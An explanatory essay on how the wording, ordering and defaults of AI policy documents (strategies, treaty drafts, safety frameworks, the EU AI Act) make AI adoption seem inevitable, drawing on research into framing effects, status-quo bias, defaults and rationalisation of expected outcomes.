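# How the framing and ordering of policy documents shapes which AI options seem inevitable

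## What does it mean for a policy document to make an AI option seem inevitable?

Governments, international bodies and companies set out their plans for artificial intelligence (AI) in policy documents such as national strategies, treaty drafts, guidance for civil servants and published safety commitments. These documents record decisions and also shape how readers make later ones, because their writers have to choose what to call the problem, which courses of action to list and in what order, and what will happen if nobody objects. Scholars of communication, politics and technology have studied such choices for decades, mostly on subjects other than AI.

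An option seems inevitable when a reader can finish the document without finding any point at which someone could have decided against it. Writers can create this impression without ever arguing for the option. The paragraph below is invented, but its phrases are ordinary. It concerns AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user with little supervision.

> (a) As AI agents are deployed across government, departments will need rules on supervision and record-keeping. (b) It is a question of when, not if, agents take over routine casework. (c) Against the 2030 baseline, in which agents process 60 per cent of benefit claims, keeping today's staffing would cost an extra £400 million a year. (d) Rollout will proceed in every department unless its head submits evidence that agents are unsuitable. (e) Ministers should settle the pace of rollout first, then the supplier,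 then the safeguards that the remaining budget allows. (f) They may choose to complete the rollout in 2028 or phase it in by 2030.

The paragraph contains no case for handing casework to agents. Six devices do the work instead.

The sentence "Departments will need clear rules as AI agents are deployed" presupposes that agents will be deployed, which means it takes deployment as given without asserting it. Linguists test for a presupposition by negating the sentence and checking whether the assumption remains. "Departments will not need clear rules as AI agents are deployed" denies the need for rules but still assumes deployment. A reader can therefore argue about rules for record-keeping, for example, while accepting that agents will be deployed. The passive verb also omits who would deploy them.

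(b) "When, not if" makes explicit the claim that was implicit in (a). This is the more honest device, because a reader can see the claim and ask for evidence. But it leaves only the timing to discuss.

(c) The baseline is the situation against which costs are measured. Suppose casework costs £1 billion a year today and is projected to cost £600 million with AI agents. Keeping the present staff on the same pay adds nothing to today's cost, but it appears as an extra £400 million if the projection is the baseline.

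(d) This wording makes adoption the default and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants something else. A department whose head is busy, unsure or on leave will get agents. If the rule were instead that no department adopts agents unless its head submits evidence that they are suitable, departments where the evidence is thin would not get them.

By the time ministers reach the safeguards, they have fixed the pace and the supplier. Those decisions rule out any safeguard that needs a slower pace or a different supplier, though no one has voted on it.

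Both options end in full rollout. The document omits the options of using AI agents in only two or three departments, improving conventional software, hiring more caseworkers, and changing nothing. These omissions are harder to notice because ministers do get a real choice.

### Frames, defaults and agendas

The invented paragraph is an example of framing. The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a way that promotes a particular reading of the matter. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. In the invented paragraph, the problem is untidy supervision, the cause is the arrival of agents, the judgment is that holding back wastes money, and the remedy is rollout with rules. Here, "frame" will mean the selection and emphasis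 in a text that define what the problem is and which remedies count. Policy scholars use the word in much the same way. *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, applies to AI policy an older account of frames as stories about "what needs fixing and how it might be fixed", and adds that an analyst should also look for what is left unsaid.

Entman gave omissions as much weight as inclusions, and his example has the same structure as device (f). Before the 1991 Gulf War, American political elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. News coverage offered two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later, and politicians seriously contested that choice. Anyone who proposed negotiation was outside that debate and so was not newsworthy. Without publicity, the idea won few supporters and so put no pressure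 on politicians to widen the debate. Entman also cautioned that salience depends on what readers already believe as well as on the text. Textual analysis of this kind can therefore show that a document contains a frame, but not that the frame changed what anyone thought.

Three more terms distinguish devices that are often grouped together as "framing". A default is what happens if nobody acts or the parties don't agree. Default-presumption language, as in (d), treats one course as the starting point and makes dissenters prove their case. Agenda setting means deciding which issues and options get considered at all, as in (f). Agenda control means influencing the outcome through the order in which people take up the options, as in (e), or through who may propose them.

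An inevitability claim states or presupposes that a development will happen whatever the reader decides. "Agents will take over routine casework" is a forecast when a newspaper prints it, but when a ministry sends the same sentence to the ministers who will decide whether this happens, it is a prediction of their own decision.

### Three claims in one word

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that someone will build it, that it will come into wide use, or that rules cannot alter its course. These claims are easy to confuse, but one does not imply the next. Supersonic airliners carried passengers for decades but never became a common way to fly. Leaded petrol spread across the world, and governments then banned it for cars, country by country.

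In the invented paragraph, the existence claim is true, since AI agents are on the market. Sentence (b) makes an adoption claim about one kind of government work. The paragraph never states the no-steering claim, yet it reads as though that claim had been established, because it mentions only rules that leave the rollout intact. Typically, a writer has good evidence for the existence claim, and the reader comes away persuaded of the adoption claim or persuaded that rules are futile.

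The distinction also helps make sense of an otherwise odd finding by Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025). *The Stories We Govern By* compares a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI may wipe out humanity, with a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and a statement of research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three outlooks present AI's path as predetermined and so narrow the options that policymakers consider. But their own reading of the texts fits poorly with this conclusion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for an international halt or strict regulation, and an "off switch", which would make no sense if nobody could steer AI. Andreessen casts regulators as impediments to development, which implies that regulation can make a difference.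 The Distributed AI Research Institute treats refusing a harmful system as a legitimate choice. Calling all three "deterministic" obscures the fact that they disagree about what is coming and whether to welcome it, and that none of them consistently claims that nobody can steer AI.

### Technological determinism and the closing of discussion

The claim that technology can't be steered rests on technological determinism, which Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, described as either of two beliefs. The first is that technology's intrinsic properties determine how it develops, so anyone who intervenes is working against the natural order. The second is that technologies, once they exist, change society in predictable ways. "Hard" determinists think technology causes these changes directly, while "soft" determinists allow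 that much of the effect comes through social structure and culture. Historians and sociologists have gathered a lot of evidence against both beliefs, showing how political and social the development of technology is and how often people use devices in ways their makers never intended.

Belief in technological determinism survived its refutation, much of which came from science and technology studies, Sally Wyatt's field. In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), Wyatt argues that her colleagues, after some 25 years of refuting determinism, should now study it, since it was not going to disappear. Her objection to it, in the extracts collected in STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019), is as much moral as factual. She says determinism "leaves no space for human choice or intervention" and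 absolves people of responsibility for the technologies they make and use.

Technological determinism survives partly because it is simple and matches daily life. According to the later chapter *Technological Determinism* (2023), people buy and use devices with very little idea of where they came from. Dotson (2015) similarly traced technocratic beliefs to the constraints under which citizens live. An official who inherits software from a contract signed before she was hired experiences something close to determinism. Language also helps the idea survive. Neeley (2008) noticed that people describe design in terms of intention but technological development in terms of inevitability, even though technological development consists largely of design.

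People mostly use "determinist" to criticize others, and the label calls for some caution. Rejecting determinism in general does not refute a forecast about one technology, and any of the three inevitability claims may be true in a particular case.

Leonardi and Jackson's study is most useful for showing what determinism does inside an argument, whether or not it is true. They took the term "discursive closure" from the communication scholar Stanley Deetz, who used it for the suppression of conflict through ways of talking that participants hardly notice. They gathered nearly 250 news articles from 1998 to 2002, along with speeches and press releases, on two contested mergers, one between the telephone company US West and the much younger network company Qwest, and the other between the internet provider AOL and the media group Time Warner. A Qwest board member said of fibre optics that "we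 can't do anything to change it", and that the company might as well take advantage. Qwest's chief executive spoke of customers who "aren't on computers yet". The word "yet" carries the same kind of presupposition as (a), and it presents customers who do not want the internet as merely late in adopting it.

Executives at AOL and Time Warner argued that television, computers and telephones were converging anyway, so their merger only followed the course of history. They also argued that convergence needed the merged company to bring it about. Leonardi and Jackson called this curious, and the two claims do conflict, because convergence that was certain to happen would not have needed the merger. The national AI strategies that Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) examined in *Talking AI into Being* also pair a development described as unstoppable with an urgent call to act on it.

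Deetz had named six mechanisms of closure, and Leonardi and Jackson found all of them in the merger talk:

- disqualification, where only certain people may speak with authority;
- naturalisation, where social arrangements pass for facts of nature;
- neutralisation, where choices about values pass for value-free ones;
- topical avoidance, where some subjects never come up;
- legitimation, where speakers attach their plan to a large shared value such as progress;
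- pacification, where they appear to take up an objection but lead the talk towards things nobody can change.

The last is the one to watch for in policy documents. When critics of the mergers raised the loss of competition, executives answered readily and at length, but about technological change. A generous consultation on record-keeping could deflect objections to the invented paragraph in the same way.

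People can dismiss an objection because they mistake it for a different one. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) retells an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester, and large farms adopted it, eliminating an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farmworkers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that, it said, benefited a handful of private interests. Many people took this complaint about public spending as opposition to technology, so its merits got little attention. Leach found a related pattern in six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, where witnesses came overwhelmingly from industry and participants cast alternative approaches to governance as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

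Leonardi and Jackson documented an attempt at closure, but did not show that it succeeded. They studied what executives told the public and did not measure what regulators, shareholders or staff came to believe. Both mergers went through, but inflated share prices and a booming internet economy contributed to that. A later theoretical article, *Indeterminacy and the Discourse of Inevitability in International Technology Management* (Leonardi, 2008), argued that talk of inevitability makes an open relationship between technology and culture look settled, and that it can serve powerful actors at the expense of others. This is plausible, but it needs evidence about readers as well as texts.

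### Two places where the wording matters

Winner held that people have the most choice about a technology when they first introduce it, before equipment, investment and habit make the early choices hard to change. Two sets of AI documents were written at roughly that stage.

One example comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 United Nations treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its member states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). A mandate sets what the group may discuss or produce, and its chair circulates successive drafts known as the rolling text. The CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Without agreement, there are no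 new rules, and each state may keep developing the weapons within existing law.

The other set comes from companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their safety frameworks are published policies on the severe risks they test for, such as help with making biological weapons, and how they will respond. Many contain if-then commitments, under which the company carries on until a model reaches a stated level of capability or risk, and must then add safeguards or stop.

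## How far do wording and defaults move decisions, including those of officials?

An experiment is needed to tell whether a document's wording changes decisions. Researchers usually split a group at random, give both halves the same decision in different words, and compare their choices. If the choices differ by more than chance would produce, the wording has had a framing effect.

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Students imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read about lives saved. The first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first. Another 155 students read about the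 same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and become less sensitive to further changes as they move away from it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone values *x* lives saved at √*x* and *x* deaths at −√*x*. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, so they prefer it to a one-in-three chance of saving 600, which is worth ⅓ × √600, or about 8.2. But losing 400 people for certain is worth −√400, or −20, so they prefer a two-in-three chance of losing 600, which is worth −⅔ × √600, or about −16.3. The preference reverses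 because the wording changes the reference point from "everyone dies" to "nobody dies".

A less famous result in the same paper is relevant to documents that split one decision into several. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73 per cent) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3 per cent chose, gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so it is better whatever happens. When a separate group of 86 people was shown the combined outcomes, all of them chose the better pair. A ministry that treats the pace of an AI rollout and its safeguards as separate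 agenda items could make the same mistake.

### How large the effect is, and when it fades

Later work has confirmed the disease result but found an effect roughly half as large. Many Labs, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in 36 samples, gave the problem to 6,271 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations (*d*), compared with 1.13 in the original study. If choices centre on an even split, an effect of 0.60 means that about 63 per cent of people take the certain option under one wording and 37 per cent under the other. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, found a similar effect, and *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* reported 0.69.

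Wording seems to affect people's choices even when the subject is real to them. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) is a possible exception. Gaines asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 about loosening COVID restrictions, and responses to the two wordings differed by only about five percentage points, which could be chance. But he had also repeated the figure of 600 in the "saved" version, which made it easier to see that the options matched. Among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, the gap was larger, at about 20 points, though there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Most other pandemic replications found effects at least as large as Many Labs had.

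These numbers apply to a narrow kind of wording. In the disease problem the two descriptions are logically equivalent, so a consistent person should answer both the same way. Kühberger separates this from emphasis framing, where the descriptions draw attention to different considerations, as when aid to the poor is called a humanitarian act or a budget problem. Policy documents mostly use emphasis framing. A reader who changes her mind after reading about costs may have learned something, so her response isn't necessarily a mistake. The figure of 0.60 is also a poor guide to how large that response will be.

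AI strategies often warn that countries that don't adopt the technology will lose out, when they could equally say that countries that adopt it will gain. Psychologists call the choice between these two wordings goal framing. Kühberger reports that meta-analyses, which pool many studies, find that it has very small and mostly insignificant effects. The warning may still persuade readers by giving them a reason to act, but there is little evidence that stating the reason as a loss adds much.

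Readers also consider who is speaking. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), the political scientist James Druckman gave people statements on government help for the poor that stressed either humanitarian need or public expense. He attributed them either to Colin Powell, the respected retired general, or to Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy television talk show. The frames moved opinion only when people thought they came from Powell. A cabinet office has more credibility with its own civil servants than with a rival government's diplomats, so its framing will probably influence the civil servants more.

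In most of these experiments, each person sees only one frame, which is rare in politics. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, exposed people to opposing frames on limits to urban growth and on a hate group's rally. When both frames were persuasive, they largely cancelled out, and people ended up near the position their own values suggested. Repeating a weak frame did little, and a weak frame set against a strong one sometimes backfired. An internal ministry paper with one author is close to the one-frame condition, but a UN draft is far from it because delegations object to phrases they dislike and propose others.

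### Officials and politicians

Officials could be swayed more or less easily than students, since they have more training and practice but also more settled opinions. To test this, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, sent an online survey to random samples of professional staff at the World Bank and at the UK's Department for International Development, which then ran British foreign aid. They got 2,878 responses.

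The survey adapted the disease problem to an outbreak that would infect 12,000 people and asked which treatment the health authorities should use. The risky treatment was chosen by 22 per cent of staff when the options described people saved and 65 per cent when they described deaths. This gap of 43 points is close to the 50 in the original experiment, and it held after Banuri and colleagues controlled for age, gender, pay grade, employer and whether the person worked on health. They acknowledge that their "saved" version was flawed because it never stated that the others would die, so a reader could have assumed that some would recover. By their reasoning, though, this should have pushed people towards the risky treatment in that version, which would have narrowed the gap.

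They also asked staff to interpret a small table of results. Some read that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that the same numbers came from a study of minimum wages and the incomes of the poor. The correct conclusion was drawn by 65 per cent of staff with the skin cream label and 45 per cent with the minimum wage label, which is worse than guessing. Staff did better when the data agreed with their own views on inequality. This matters for any rule that adopts a technology "unless the evidence shows it is unsuitable", because the officials who apply the rule will have views about the technology.

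At a retreat, 81 of the department's economists answered the questions alone in the morning, then discussed and answered them in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the table rose by 12 per cent, although some of that may have come from seeing the question twice. Their 17-point framing gap did not shrink. The World Bank's brief on the research suggests this is because the disease problem has no right answer for a colleague to point out. Each pair also saw only one of the two wordings, so nobody could notice the inconsistency. Reviewers who all read the same draft also have no second wording to compare it with.

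Elected politicians respond in much the same way. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to samples of the public. According to their *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*, 154 politicians took the disease problem. The share choosing the risky option was 41 per cent when the wording described gains and 80 per cent when it described losses. Among 1,557 citizens, the shares were 36 and 71 per cent. The sample of politicians was small, and responses from the 29 Israeli members did not differ reliably between wordings.

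A second task is closer to what happens in AI policy documents. Sheffer and colleagues offered 377 politicians two economic plans, one with 3 per cent growth and a 3 per cent deficit, the other with 5 per cent of each, and varied which plan they described as the status quo. The 3 per cent plan was chosen by 69 per cent of politicians when it was the status quo, and by 34 per cent when the other plan was. Among citizens, the same change raised support for the 3 per cent plan from 40 to 68 per cent.

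Sheffer and colleagues found that, overall, 67 per cent of politicians and 64 per cent of citizens chose the plan labelled as the status quo. They conclude that politicians favour the status quo more than the public does, but their figures support this only weakly. The margins of error overlap, Canada accounts for most of the difference, and in Belgium citizens chose the labelled plan slightly more often than politicians did. It is safer to conclude that holding office did not make people less susceptible to the label. The researchers also tried making politicians more accountable for the choice, which had no reliable effect.

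Bar-Hillel (2004), in *Loss Aversion and Status-Quo Label Bias*, found a similar pattern when people rated policies and listed their pros and cons. The status-quo label alone made a policy more attractive. In real life the label often carries information, since people know how an existing policy works and changing it costs money. But a writer can also apply the label to something that doesn't exist yet, such as the "2030 baseline" in the invented paragraph on AI agents.

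Officials usually choose on behalf of other people, and some earlier research suggested that this makes people bolder. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* gave professionals framing tasks set in a concrete context and found hardly any difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others. All of these tasks were hypothetical. A minister deciding on a real programme has advisers, lobbyists, a budget and months to think. Any of these might weaken a framing effect, but advisers can also introduce one. Banuri and colleagues mention staff who pick sympathetic reviewers, steer meetings through the agenda and hide contestable assumptions in footnotes.

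### Why people keep the default

A default can change a decision without any argument for either option. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed; of those who had to opt out, 82 per cent stayed in; and when there was no default and people had to choose, 79 per cent agreed. Most people in this sample were willing to donate, but the opt-in form recorded many of them as unwilling.

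People keep defaults for at least three reasons. The simplest is inertia, since changing a default takes effort and people put it off. The second is loss aversion. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and they compare alternatives with the default, so what they would give up by leaving it counts for more than what they would get. The third is that a default can look like advice. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) asked people to imagine that they were setting a donation policy. Those who favoured donation were more likely to make it the default. Other participants, shown a default, inferred what the policymaker favoured. So a person who follows a default may be sensibly taking it as a sign of what the policymaker recommends.

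All three could affect a department head who learns that AI agents will arrive unless she objects. She may be too busy to write the objection. She may already have a share of the rollout budget, which she would have to return if she objected. Or she may conclude that the centre of government has looked into agents and thinks they are safe. The default's effect depends on her trust in whoever wrote it only in the last case.

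*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants and found an average effect size of 0.68. Defaults had more influence when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. They worked better for consumer choices and less well for environmental ones, and a few had no effect or backfired.

The published average effect of "nudges" is probably too high. Nudges, which include defaults, change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) re-examines the largest meta-analysis of nudges, by Mertens and colleagues (2022), which combined 447 effects from 212 publications into an average of 0.43. Most studies in this field reported a positive effect, often a statistically significant one, which is suspicious because journals are more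 likely to publish experiments that worked. Mertens and colleagues calculated that correcting for a moderate bias of this kind would lower their average to about 0.31. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) used a different correction and got 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14.

Mertens and colleagues replied in the same journal, stressing that effects vary widely between interventions and settings. Maier and colleagues had also found this variation, and had accepted that some nudges may work even if the average one does not. An average across reminder letters, smaller plates and pension enrolment is hard to apply to any one of them. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of unpublished failures by obtaining the complete records of two American government nudge units. Across 126 trials with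 about 23 million people, nudges had a small positive effect, raising the behaviour they targeted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. However, hardly any of those trials changed a default.

The best evidence for defaults comes from rules that people lived under. Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86 per cent among those hired under the new rule and 49 per cent among comparable employees hired shortly before. A gap that large at a single firm is hard to attribute to selective publication. The effects of defaults therefore look more robust than those of most nudges, though 0.68 is better read as an upper estimate than a typical one.

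Another limit is that a default can change recorded consent far more than it changes the number of donations, as organ donation shows. Johnson and Goldstein reported consent rates above 99 per cent in Austria, which had an opt-out rule, and 12 per cent in Germany, which had an opt-in rule. Yet they estimated that an opt-out rule raised actual donations by only about 16 per cent. Donations also depend on what families tell doctors and on whether hospitals have the staff and equipment for transplants.

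### How legal drafting builds a default

Lawyers set defaults deliberately. A legal presumption states the starting position, who must prove otherwise, how strong their proof must be, and what happens if the proof is unclear. The rule for unclear proof matters most when evidence is scarce, as it usually is with a new technology.

Suppose 100 government departments are considering AI agents. Twenty can prove that agents suit them, twenty can prove the opposite, and sixty can't prove either. If departments must adopt agents unless they prove them unsuitable, 80 will adopt them. If they must prove agents suitable before adopting them, only 20 will. The evidence is the same in both cases, and the difference doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or biased. Raising the standard of proof leaves more departments unable to prove either, so the default determines what more of them do.

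The EU's AI Act of 2024, American export controls and the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence each set a starting position that others have to displace.

| Text | Starting position | Who must displace it | What they must show | If the proof is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for a general-purpose model above the compute threshold | The model poses systemic risk | The company that provides it | Well-supported arguments that this model is an exception | Extra safety duties apply |
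| US export licence under a "presumption of denial" | No licence | The exporter | Enough to persuade the licensing officials | No export |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibition | Whoever wants to build it | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | The prohibition stays |

The EU threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model. The Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Below the threshold, the Commission must instead make the case for putting a model in this class.

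This presumption is rebuttable, meaning the provider can overturn it with evidence. It affects only how the model is classified. A provider that fails to rebut it may still sell the model, but has more duties. The Act makes the provider show that a model is not risky, but still treats developing large models as the normal course.

A presumption of denial goes further, because exporters can't ship their goods unless they persuade officials. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department applied one to advanced AI chips bound for China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Applications for some other destinations got a presumption of approval, so the default for the same chip depended on where it was going. In January 2026 the department moved some chips for China, in the class of Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review with conditions attached. Exporters still needed a licence, but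 refusal was no longer the default. A presumption of denial has no fixed standard of proof, unlike a presumption in court, and officials have wide discretion in applying it.

The Statement on Superintelligence uses the same structure to stop a technology. Its signatories, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), "not lifted before" both conditions are met. Scientists disagree about whether anyone could control such a system, and under the Statement's rule that disagreement keeps the ban in place. If the rule instead allowed development until scientists agreed that it was too dangerous, the same disagreement would let it continue. Critics can object that a technology this contested will never win broad consensus, so the ban would be permanent in practice. Supporters can answer that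 people who might endanger everyone should have to convince others besides their own investors.

The Statement does not specify who would judge the consensus, how much public support is enough, or how anyone would enforce the ban. It is a short public appeal with no legal force, so by default companies may still develop more capable systems within existing law. Even so, it shows that wording that sets a default does not always favour building more AI.

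### What does not carry over to states and firms

Most research on defaults concerns private choices that people make without much thought, whereas treaty negotiators are paid to think about the text. If a government has sent lawyers for several years to defend the outcome that a default produces, inertia is a poor explanation for why its delegation leaves the default in place.

The effect sizes can't be applied to negotiations either. An effect of 0.68 describes how many more people in a large group end up with the default, but a negotiation produces one outcome. Under a consensus rule, a treaty clause fails if one delegation blocks it, even if more of the others have come to favour it, whereas a pension plan gains members when 37 per cent more employees join.

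In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a state that prefers the default of no new rules can preserve it simply by withholding consent. That choice may be rational, so the default's survival is not evidence of bias. Its survival may reflect bargaining power, which consumer experiments leave out because their participants don't need anyone else's agreement.

A default's implied recommendation is also weaker between rivals. A diplomat who finds a new presumption in an opponent's draft will take it as a demand, rather than as the friendly advice an employee may see in a pension default. Druckman's result on distrusted sources is consistent with this, although he tested members of the public reading about domestic issues.

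Unlike a pension saver, a company that pauses while its competitors continue may lose customers, staff and investment. Companies also write the defaults in their own safety policies and can change them, as Anthropic later did.

Some of the evidence still applies to individuals within governments. Before a government takes a position, someone drafts a briefing, someone else summarises it, and a minister reads the summary. Banuri et al. and Sheffer et al. tested people in these jobs. A small delegation with no AI specialist may rely on the chair's draft much as an employee relies on the standard pension form. In such cases, wording could plausibly influence what a state asks for, even if it has little effect on what rivals concede.

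Burdens of proof can work between states too, but someone must have the authority to judge the proof. The European Commission has that role under the AI Act, and licensing officials have it for exports. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no such body, so if its members agreed to presume a certain kind of weapon unlawful unless its owner could show otherwise, each state would judge its own evidence.

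## Does saying "when, not if" change what people want?

The phrase "when, not if" presents an outcome as certain without giving readers a reason to want it. Some readers may rationalise the outcome, finding it more desirable because they expect it. Others may instead show reactance, resenting the threat to their freedom and placing more value on what they stand to lose.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, looked for rationalisation in the week before the American presidential election of 2000. They approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University, and gave each person one of five forecasts credited to experts with an excellent record. The forecasts ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each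 man's presidency would be. Republicans rated either candidate higher when his victory seemed more likely. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell, but the slight rise in their ratings of Bush as his chances improved could have been due to chance. Ratings from people without a party showed no trend.

An election forecast also tells people how popular a candidate is, so some may have favoured the likely winner because others did. To rule this out, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. The higher the stated chance, the less students minded a very large increase and the more they liked a very large cut. For small changes, the stated chance made no difference. Students always preferred cuts to increases, so expecting a very large increase made them dislike it less but did not make them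 want it.

Readers don't necessarily accept a probability they are given. Kay and colleagues asked another 183 students to rate how likely these changes were on a nine-point scale. The average rating was 4.3 among those who had read "20 per cent", 4.6 for "50 per cent" and 6.0 for "80 per cent".

### Why near-certainty can backfire

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) reports that people rationalise a restriction that is certain and react against one that might still fail. In the first study, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing else. A second read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students supported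 lower limits more when the law was certain and less when it depended on a vote. Frequent drivers accounted for both effects.

The second group might have reasoned that a law nobody opposed was probably a good one. A further experiment tested this by telling 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. If people were only judging the law's merits, the country should not have mattered much. But a ban that was certain to pass made people care less about being able to use a phone while driving only if it applied to them. When an American ban still faced a vote, they cared more, and it made little difference whether the chance of defeat was "quite small" or "reasonable".

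These experiments were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second. In the speed-limit study, the reactance effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Laurin and colleagues caution that people may find some restrictions too sudden or repugnant to rationalise, even when they are certain to take effect.

The two papers seem to conflict. Both outcomes were uncertain, but Stanford students disliked a large fee increase less when it was 80 per cent likely than when it was 20 per cent likely, whereas American drivers resisted a ban that was very likely. This is possibly because the fee forecast mentioned no vote, while the uncertain ban came with a vote that could defeat it. Reactance may depend less on the probability than on whether the text shows readers that the outcome could still be stopped. If so, a document that doesn't mention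 that a decision still has to be made would meet less resistance than one that calls the same outcome "very likely, subject to a vote". The difference could equally well arise because a fee increase takes money from students but, unlike a ban, doesn't forbid them anything.

*Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) reports that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. This suggests that a presupposition such as "as AI agents are deployed" could meet less resistance than an explicit "when, not if". The finding about mental capacity may also apply to officials who have forty pages to read before a meeting.

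In both sets of experiments, only people with a stake in the outcome changed their attitudes. Ministers who approve an AI rollout may feel little need to rationalise it, since agents will not replace them. Caseworkers have more at stake but usually don't vote on the plan.

People can rationalise a change more once it takes effect than when they only expect it. *Inaugurating Rationalization*, published by Laurin in 2018, describes three field studies of changes that people already knew were coming. San Franciscans rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles more in the days just after it took effect than just before, as did Ontarians with a smoking ban and Americans with Donald Trump's presidency. A few days is too short for most people to have learned much about how a policy works in practice. However, Laurin could not randomly assign people to live under a ban, and news coverage changed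 at the same time. The shift is also not universal. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade, but that attitudes moved less after its ruling on same-sex marriage.

### Experiments on AI forecasts and AI races

Few experiments have directly tested whether calling AI inevitable changes support for regulating it or slowing it down. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came close in March 2024. They told three groups of American adults that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that, among 2,440 people, the forecasts taken together raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change support for a universal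 basic income, job retraining or limits on automation. Earlier dates generally had no more effect than later ones. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more credible, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

This is a rough test of "when, not if", since three groups read that the technology was coming and a fourth didn't. But many people in the fourth group probably expected it anyway. The forecast also described something harmful, which gives people a reason to want protection and a reason to resign themselves, and these two effects could have cancelled out.

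Optimistic and pessimistic statements about AI have measurable but small effects on policy views. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read one of three fictitious political statements on automation and AI, and the rest read none. Among those who read none, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. A statement that promised higher productivity and new jobs lowered this share by 2.6 percentage points, while one that predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs raised it by 6.7.

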